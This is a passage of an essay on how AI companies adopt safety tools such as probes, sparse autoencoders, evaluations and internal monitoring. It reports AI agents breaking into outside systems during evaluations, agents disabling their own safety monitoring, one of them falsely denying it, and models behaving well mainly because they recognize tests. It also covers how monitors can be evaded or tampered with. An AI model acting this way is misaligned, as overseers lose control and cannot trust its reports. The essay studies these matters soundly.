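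Two later studies support parts of it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so the model's predictions seem to depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

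Understanding each neuron still might not be enough to understand the whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token (a word or part of a word) when all were allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. An engineer explaining one decision by a large model would therefore have far more neurons to examine, even if each were easy to interpret.

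The main attraction of neurons is that they require less setup. A team doesn't have to train a sparse autoencoder, or collect labeled examples as it would for a probe. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but better than a keyword search. Neurons were more promising for audits, where they helped find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had deliberately altered. A company with thousands of labeled attacks would probably still choose a probe for production, but someone investigating an unfamiliar model without knowing what to label might reasonably start with neurons.

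### Putting probes into Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the best account of an interpretability tool reaching production. The Google DeepMind team wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because attackers ask many of the same questions as people who defend computer systems.

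Their basic linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The long prompts contained up to about a million tokens, mostly ordinary code, with a harmful request somewhere inside. The probe missed these attacks because it averaged its scores across all tokens. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 2, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt that averages above 0. The request alone averages 2, so the probe flags it. Inside a 900,000-token prompt of ordinary code, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it.

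One new design, MultiMax, bases its decision on the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. It missed almost none of the long attacks but raised far more false alarms. A long prompt contains many harmless tokens, any of which could score highly by accident. If one harmless token in a million did so, a 900,000-token prompt would have about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

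Kramár and colleagues selected a design for further experiments that takes a weighted average of the scores in each run of ten neighboring tokens and uses the highest average. A short harmful passage can still stand out, but a single stray token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
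| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, runs of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. The selected probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts, which greatly reduces friction for a team that has to retrain its probes repeatedly. The team also had AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, try about 2,500 designs. This closed roughly half the gap between a basic attention probe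 and the best performance the team thought possible.

The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, which shows how much the team worried about false alarms. The weighting is reasonable because attacks are rare. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and caught about 91% of short attacks. If 100 of every million prompts were attacks, it would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. These false alarms could affect paying customers, who would have good reason to complain, whereas a security scanner's false alarms are left to the engineer to deal with.

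The team reduced errors further by combining the probe with Flash. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. (The paper also describes one probe as better on its own than every language model tested, but its main results give Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro lower errors. The uncertainty is wide enough that "comparable" is safer.)

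If a company spends $100 million a year answering customers' requests, checking every request with an equally capable model could cost another $100 million. At the ratios in the paper, the combination would cost about $2 million, and the probe alone less than $10,000. These figures leave out the engineers' time. The paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgments name 15 other people for work on adding probes to Gemini.

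Google put probes for detecting cyberattacks into the versions of Gemini that customers use, and Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the deployment. Each obstacle they describe concerns usefulness or friction: missed attacks, false alarms, or the cost of training or running the probes. Prestige may have helped the team get staff and attention, but it couldn't solve technical problems such as making a probe work on a million-token prompt. Once deployed, the probes ran by default, so no customer or individual engineer had to choose them. The paper is about engineering, however, and contains little information about who inside Google had to approve the deployment or what persuaded them.

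The probes are also far from a complete defense. When the team had a model rewrite attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them, compared with 21% for Flash. On jailbreaks that were already public, the probe missed 2% and Flash missed 9%. The team doesn't claim to have made much difference against attackers who adapt to the defense.

### One insider's account

Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a monitor has to be cheap, because one that doubles the cost of running Gemini doubles the budget Google needs for it. He called probes "really boring" and said he had become a convert because they work. At least for him, their lack of glamour didn't matter once the evidence was good.

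He also played down his own team's success. When the interviewer mentioned that probes had detected harmful requests 99.9% of the time, Nanda said this was technically true but would impress people more than it should, because hardly anyone had yet had a chance to try to defeat such a monitor.

Nanda also said that machine learning had a cultural tendency to judge a system by its output and not to think about what happens in between, which could make it hard for interpretability researchers to persuade their colleagues. An engineer who thinks that way may see explaining a model's internal workings as somebody else's job. Probes require less of such an engineer than sparse autoencoders do, because a probe produces a score that the engineer can test like any other classifier's. This is an inference from one remark, and Nanda didn't offer it as an explanation for why Google adopted probes.

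His testimony is valuable because few people have seen both the research and its use in a major product. But he leads the team that made these choices and co-wrote the main papers comparing and deploying the tools, so his interview adds detail to the papers' account without independently confirming it. A production engineer who had argued against the probes might remember different obstacles.

### Audits before release

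Sparse autoencoders have done better in audits. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a contest in which Anthropic researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and several teams tried to find it. Most eventually did, but a team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. Its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. One contest with so few teams can't show how much the tool helped, since that person may have been good at finding hidden goals anyway.

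Anthropic's own researchers then used the method to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internal activity. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one version of the model and used it to compare an early version with the final one. In tests that tempted the model to misbehave, some of the features that had strengthened most were related to fake or fictional content. This suggested that the model increasingly represented the tests as artificial, which would make its good behavior in them less reassuring.

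The researchers checked this by suppressing those features while the model worked through 100 tempting scenarios. Normally, the model wrote that it was being tested in more than 80% of cases, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the features raised misbehavior to as much as 8–9%, while suppressing ten random features left it at zero. Simpler methods also worked, such as suppressing the difference between the model's activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on "The following is a real scenario". But someone had to think of that contrast first, whereas the researchers had used the autoencoder to find the change without specifying what to look for.

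The audit changed how Anthropic interpreted its tests, since part of the model's apparent improvement over earlier models seemed to depend on recognizing that it was being tested. The company concluded that it needed more realistic tests and recommended that audits like this become standard. The write-up doesn't mention any change to the release. But the news was fairly good, since Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse overall than its predecessors even with the features suppressed, so this isn't evidence that managers would ignore bad news.

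Anthropic has kept using these methods. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists autoencoder features for concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". By November 2026, the company was publishing a score, comparable across models, for how far a model's awareness of being tested had shaped its behavior. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and an AI judge scored it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

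Repeated use on successive models is good evidence of retention, at least at this company, but weaker evidence that anyone acts on the findings. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behavior, an effect the suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 were meant to measure. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how much the 43% should reduce confidence in the model.

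Friction helps explain why sparse autoencoders have lasted longer in audits than as detectors of harmful prompts. Auditors use them on selected transcripts, not on every customer request, and a misleading feature wastes a specialist's time without blocking anyone's work. Facebook's security engineers similarly tolerated more false alarms than its other developers did. The autoencoders also have a clearer advantage in audits, because behavioral tests alone can't reveal a suspicion that doesn't appear in the model's output. Prestige may also contribute, since publishing findings about a model's internals makes a company seem careful and scientifically serious. The system cards can't show how much that matters to the people who decide whether to fund the audits.

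## Evaluations and monitoring inside AI companies

Evaluations and monitors burden different people at different times. An AI company runs an evaluation at a particular time, often shortly before a release, and a bad result can delay that release. A monitor runs whenever the model does, so it can interrupt an engineer's work on any day.

Companies probably adopt evaluations and monitors for different reasons. A few specialists usually choose and run an evaluation, so adoption should depend on how much work it takes and how much they learn from it. Whether anyone acts on a bad result should depend more on the deadline and on who has the authority to move it. Most engineers don't choose a monitor, because it runs by default. Their colleagues' habits should therefore matter less than whether managers require the monitor, how much computing it uses and how often it raises false alarms.

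Companies have reason to use both evaluations and monitoring. Some failures appear only across the full range of real-world use, as Sheahan (2026) argued for OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. Monitoring may catch problems that nobody thought to write an evaluation for.

### Sharing evaluation software

Engineers who build an evaluation from scratch must write software that gives a model its tasks, lets it use tools, scores its answers and records what it did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offers a free framework called Inspect that does most of this. An engineer still has to write the tasks and decide what counts as success, but can then run the same test on models from different companies.

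METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, had its own evaluation software, Vivaria, before it moved to the Inspect framework. Pride in its own work would have been a reason to keep Vivaria, but Inspect offered a practical advantage because groups that use the same framework can exchange tests without rewriting them. METR has also built Hawk, a platform for running Inspect evaluations, and its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists Hawk's release as open-source software.

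Other people's adoption can make a tool more useful even to an engineer who doesn't care what they think. In the threshold model, each new user of Inspect raises its value to the next one by increasing the supply of tests, not by adding social pressure. An outside evaluator who tests many companies' models gains the most from this, while an AI company that mainly tests its own models on its own systems gains less. The companies' risk reports don't show how many of their teams use Inspect, so we can't infer from its popularity among evaluators how common it is among ordinary engineers.

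### Testing against a deadline

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a model before its planned release (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster. This is plausible, but the tests still have to measure the right thing, and people need time to investigate strange results.

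Anthropic gave a clearer example of how haste can make a search less thorough. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

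The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material to share with METR, and they revealed a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Members of Congress had also pressed Anthropic on whether there were more incidents. A follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that the original three incidents were the only ones.

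The same tradeoff applies to a deadline for a disclosure as to one for a product release. A second audience, METR, got Anthropic to assemble the transcripts it had missed. Anthropic might have found them eventually anyway, but an engineer who knows that an outsider will check the work has a social reason to be thorough.

Companies sometimes delay a release and cite safety as the reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts delaying its Mythos model among the safety decisions that cost the company money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces Amodei's list, accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. A delay alone therefore doesn't show how much any safety test mattered.

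### Rules that companies can rewrite

Deadlines matter less if a rule specifies who must approve a release and on what evidence. AI companies have written such rules for themselves, and laws now add others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces the most serious risks from its models, and how it plans to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act.

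The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. This makes evaluations before release easier to enforce than monitoring inside the company. A regulator can see that a model has been released and ask for the assessment that should have come with it, but would find it much harder to see that a research team had run an agent without monitoring.

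OpenAI has a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, for managing the most severe risks. OpenAI (2026) wrote that this policy remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Those practices may be stricter than the law, but they are easier for the company to change.

Version 3 of Anthropic's main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own if the company couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review of the new version, describes the policy's design principle as flexibility combined with a "strong argument" for safety, and notes that Anthropic can change the contents at any time. According to Nathan Calvin, whose criticism Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a separate compliance framework has no binding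 provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

Flexible rules are useful when models change every few months, because a fixed rule could require engineers to keep running a test that every new model passes easily. But an engineer who wants to delay a release is in a weaker position if the people who want the release can also revise the rule. GitHub's two-factor login requirement was stronger in this respect, because the developers who had to comply couldn't rewrite it.

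A mandatory safeguard can also fail to run. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers didn't run on a large set of conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The company took eleven months to notice. Because people don't have to decide to use a filter that runs by default, they may not notice when it is missing.

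### Which tests bring prestige

Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do, such as solve mathematics problems or write software. A company can use a good score to show that its model beats a rival's, and the engineers who improved the model can point to the score as evidence of their work. Companies and engineers have less to boast about from a safety test if every company uses a different one.

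Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly tested their models on different benchmarks for responsible AI, which made their results hard to compare. They reported the same well-known capability benchmarks much more consistently. This evidence is now more than two years old, and it covers what companies publish rather than whom engineers admire or managers promote.

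Outside evaluators sometimes avoid comparisons too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, partly because it depends on good relationships with them. That may have helped persuade all four to take part, but it also meant no company could gain much prestige by coming first.

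Amodei thinks prestige from capabilities can help spread safety practices. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company raises the industry's standard by showing that responsible development is possible. He argues that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. If he is right, engineers and executives will copy a monitor used by the maker of a leading model sooner than an equally good one used by a less successful company.

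Researchers could test this claim about prestige between companies by tracking when each company adopted a practice and checking whether companies followed whoever had the best models at the time. They would need to exclude practices that every company adopted because of the same law or the same scare. Nobody can run this test with the documents companies publish now, because they often describe a safeguard without giving the date each team started using it.

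### OpenAI's monitoring in 2026

OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents before the incidents that made its monitoring famous. According to a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, the monitor had caught everything employees had reported on their own, as well as behavior they hadn't reported. One commenter objected that this was a weak test, because employees' reports don't show how the monitor would handle an attack designed to evade it.

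OpenAI focused its monitoring on staff use of its most advanced models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The company considered these activities the riskiest, but it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

In July, it came to light that a model built for long tasks had behaved in ways that OpenAI's evaluations hadn't caught before staff started using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and added a monitor that examines an agent's whole course of action. It also gave users more control over the model before letting a limited number of them return.

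During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these restrictions caused great cost and delay.

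In August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. By then it had a second reason for caution, because early evidence suggested its upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

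| Period | What OpenAI monitored |
|---|---|
| Before the July incidents | Mainly staff use of advanced models and advanced reinforcement learning runs |
| August | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as an earlier model called Sol; all use of Astra with tools |
| October | Every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra |

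The last row comes from OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). An outside review by METR also found gaps in what the company's internal monitoring covers, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

The monitoring announced in August starts with small classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it produces each token, much as Google's probes do for Gemini. They pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more compute and examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely violation of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

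Those teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same rule. When people are unsure, the rule requires someone to justify continuing an expensive run, whereas an ordinary alert system requires someone to justify stopping it.

How quickly people act on alerts could matter as much as the quality of the alerts. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case described by OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. The agent had another two and a half hours to work before the run stopped, but a company that counted only detection times would have called this a success.

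OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes this pause and a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. People still have to give the order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

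These reviews make evaluation a little more like monitoring, because the company now has to examine the evidence at more than one point. Before, the obvious moment to stop a model was its public release, when staff might already have been using it for months. The reviews could still become a formality if reviewers are under pressure to approve, so it would help to know how often they refuse.

### Why the monitoring spread when it did

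The timing suggests that incidents drove OpenAI to expand its monitoring. The company already had a monitor, but it extended the monitoring requirement to many more runs only after the events of July. Staff motives alone don't explain that timing, since some staff presumably cared about safety as much in June as in August.

Engineers' concerns may explain why the company already had a monitor to extend. Somebody had to propose it, build it and persuade the company to pay for it before a public incident made the need obvious. An incident can also give such people more influence. An engineer who asked for wider monitoring in June might have been told that it would slow research, but that objection would have been much weaker after the company's own agents had broken into another company's systems. In that case, wider monitoring would have required both the incident and the engineer's concern.

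Another explanation is that OpenAI was reacting to what it knew about its newer models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes pursued aims their developers didn't intend. Mowshowitz thinks this may have been the main reason the response was so forceful. OpenAI itself cites both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. An evaluation of Astra directly triggered the wider monitoring requirement of August 7, so at least part of the expansion would probably have happened without the incident.

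After its own incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and built a new classifier for those runs. It also widened its monitoring to cover most other internal use of advanced agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on August 31, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

Both leading companies had just discovered that their agents had got into other people's systems, so they may have been responding separately to similar problems, rather than one copying the other. Two companies aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. A better test would be to check whether companies with no incident of their own also adopted such monitoring, and whether they did so before any regulator asked.

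OpenAI accepted a roughly 20% increase in the computing used by the model activity it monitors, which gives some idea of how far its priorities moved. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the monitor uses computing power that researchers would like to use themselves. Anthropic, meanwhile, said it didn't need to slow down.

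Friction didn't prevent adoption in this case, but it may determine whether the monitoring lasts. Ryan and colleagues found that breaches often changed developers' priorities only briefly. A 20% overhead will seem larger once the memory of July fades, especially if a competitor gets by with less. The rule about stopping runs will be similarly hard to maintain if most of the alerts turn out to be false.

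Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This is sensible, because neither prestige nor conscientiousness would solve the problem. An engineer who fully supports monitoring can still start an agent through a route that the monitor doesn't cover.

### What outsiders could learn about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long appendix on internal monitoring that covers checks made after an agent has acted, safeguards that can block an action, tests of the monitors themselves and important limitations. This is far more than most software companies publish about their internal tools. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the 186-page document, notes that monitoring did not cover all employees or all usage, and that people reviewed about 50 cases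 a week.

Fifty cases a week could be plenty or far too few, depending on how reliably automated checks select the right ones. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents, its initial scan flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. People reviewing 50 a week would have needed more than 3,500 years to get through them, so Anthropic had Claude review them. We can therefore tell little about the quality of the monitoring from the number of cases people read unless we also know how often the automated reviewer misses something.

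For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published one. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They still thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause it, and less because of the safeguards or the models' training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so the low rating is weak evidence that monitoring works.

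Jurkovic and colleagues called the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, so they judged Anthropic's description of its monitoring and didn't inspect the systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR reports that the minor changes it made in response to the company's comments didn't alter its conclusions.

A company can be justified in withholding a monitor's weaknesses, because a detailed public list would help attackers and perhaps future models trained on it. But readers then have to trust either the company or a reviewer who has seen the list. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic disclosed much that it didn't have to, including an instance of unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. This candor is reassuring, but readers still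 have to assume that the company didn't leave out anything worse.

Outside reviewers sometimes get companies to change what they publish. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Since October 15, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

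Giving reviewers more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers couldn't check most of the reasoning behind them.

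Any of the four companies in METR's study could have dropped out without the public learning of it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant. These concessions are reasonable for a voluntary project, but they probably make published accounts somewhat more flattering to the companies than a random sample of internal records would be.

None of the companies' accounts gives usage rates by team. We don't know whether product engineers run fewer evaluations than safety researchers, whether monitored teams raise objections more often than unmonitored ones, or how many alerts people dismiss because they are busy. The studies of Copilot CLI and security scanners could compare people who used a tool with people who didn't, but for AI companies we can compare only a company's announcements before and after an event.

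### When the engineer is an AI agent

Claude writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merges into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). At a company like this, the direct user of a scanner or test is often an AI agent. An agent doesn't get bored with warnings or resent the time a scan takes. If its instructions require a scan before every change, it can scan code thousands of times a day, so it is fairly easy to get an agent to start using a tool and keep using it.

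In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

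An engineer who switches off a noisy scanner to finish a job may look similar to these agents, but the reasons may be quite different. It would be a mistake to assume that the agents found monitoring annoying or wanted to fit in. In Vaid's experiments, agents' readiness to copy an accepted cheat varied enormously between models, so how a company trains its agents may matter more than anything like human peer pressure.

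Human motives still matter, but at different points. A manager decides whether finishing quickly matters more than following the rules. An engineer writes the instructions and may leave them vague. Someone else decides whether an agent has permission to change the monitor's settings. If that person denies permission, an agent that misreads its instructions will do much less damage, whatever the reason for the misreading.

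Training can also teach a model to evade a safety tool. If a company lowers a model's score whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model might learn to stop cheating, or to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Anthropic modified the classifier for its training runs to avoid encouraging such evasion. Facebook's programmers could similarly make a warning go away without making the code any safer.

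Rein argues that companies should treat the systems that record and display agents' activity as critical to security, because an agent might tamper with them. Agents have mostly left plenty of evidence so far, but the people who review it increasingly rely on other AI systems to select and summarize it, as Anthropic did with its 9.2 million transcripts. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

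If automated reviewers read the transcripts, a company could have high usage figures for its safety tools while very few people looked at what the tools found. The company would need to check the reviewers regularly, for instance by planting known problems among the transcripts and counting how many reach a person. Somebody would also need the authority to stop the work when the reviewers missed too many. Engineers' willingness to run a tool would matter less than their willingness to do this checking, which is repetitive, rarely finds anything and is unlikely to impress their colleagues.

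## Staff identity and safety decisions at AI companies

If checking automated reviewers is dull and impresses nobody, people who already care about safety are the most likely to do it. AI companies employ many such people, and some joined because they were worried about AI. One might expect a company full of them to adopt more safety measures than its rivals.

"Safety-minded" can refer to how much an employee cares about preventing harm, how a company presents itself to recruits, customers and investors, or who has the authority to delay a release, stop a training run or pay for a monitor. An engineer can have strong convictions and work for a company known for caution, yet have no say over a launch. Ryan and colleagues' survey suggested a similar gap among ordinary developers, many of whom cared about security but worked in organizations that did little about it.

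### A safety company's grade

The closest thing to a comparison of AI companies is a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. In the 2026 edition, Anthropic ranked first among nine companies with a score of 2.66, a C+, and led five of the six categories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with scores from 0.65 down to 0.33.

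The result fits the idea that identity helps, since Anthropic is also the company best known for presenting itself as careful. But the institute grades companies on public data and on what they choose to send it. A company that wants to look safe has more reason to publish, and would score better even if its engineers used the same tools as engineers elsewhere.

The details fit the idea less well. OpenAI led in risk assessment, the category closest to the evaluations engineers run. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits this to a broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without becoming known as a safety company. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws.

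Whistleblowing policies tell employees how to report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that urges AI companies to publish theirs. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Koch praised Anthropic for agreeing to do so without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. OpenAI had published its policy earlier, but only after a scandal embarrassed it into acting. Anthropic's safety identity may have made it more willing to publish.

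### What staff can threaten to withhold

A company's identity as safety-focused could lead to more safety measures by attracting employees who want them. Even Anthropic's critics think its reputation attracts staff. But a recruit who cares about safety may work on improving a model's coding skills and never choose a safety tool or approve a release.

Employees who are hard to replace also have bargaining power because they can quit, as Shlegeris assumes in his model. But the people who care most about safety may be the ones a careless company can most easily do without. A company that cares only about speed would lose little if its evaluation team resigned, while losing five of the eight people who know how to keep a huge training run going could delay its work by months. Employees' concern about safety should therefore have the most influence when it spreads beyond the safety teams.

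Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. A resignation like this can embarrass a company, but it also removes a critic. If the most worried employees keep leaving, those who remain will be more comfortable with the company's practices, and it may have fewer internal arguments without becoming any safer.

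Employees can also apply pressure together. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on military use of their AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company wouldn't let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to run weapons without human control.

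That refusal is some of the best evidence that a company can keep to its stated values when doing so is expensive, though it doesn't reveal whether executives or staff insisted on it. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually retreated from earlier bans on military uses. Staff pressure didn't prevent this, although the companies might have gone further without it.

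### Pacing the Frontier

The largest display of staff concern was the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies building advanced AI. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

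Signing such a letter is much safer than objecting alone, because a company can punish one engineer who wants to slow down but can hardly punish hundreds of employees, including senior executives. The list of signatures also shows employees how many colleagues share a worry they may have kept to themselves. In Granovetter's terms, it lets people see whether enough others have signed to reach their own threshold for joining.

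The letter is weaker evidence that staff can force a company to change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI endorsed its aim. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces OpenAI's statement, in which the company accepted that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and offered to help the government prepare. Employees don't need much bargaining power to get their employer to agree with a request addressed to somebody else. The signatories didn't ask any company to run another evaluation or monitor another team.

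There is some sign that the letter changed how people talked. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and OpenAI's August account of its new restrictions had "pacing" in its title. The restrictions themselves are better explained by the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had disclosed the breach a week before the letter appeared, and Altman said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

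The letter may still have made the pause easier to accept. A manager who has to tell staff to stop their experiments will have less trouble if many of them have just signed a statement in favor of being able to slow down. Researchers could test this by comparing whether teams with many signatories complained less about the pause, or asked for fewer exemptions, than teams with few signatories at the same company.

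### Anthropic's pause commitment

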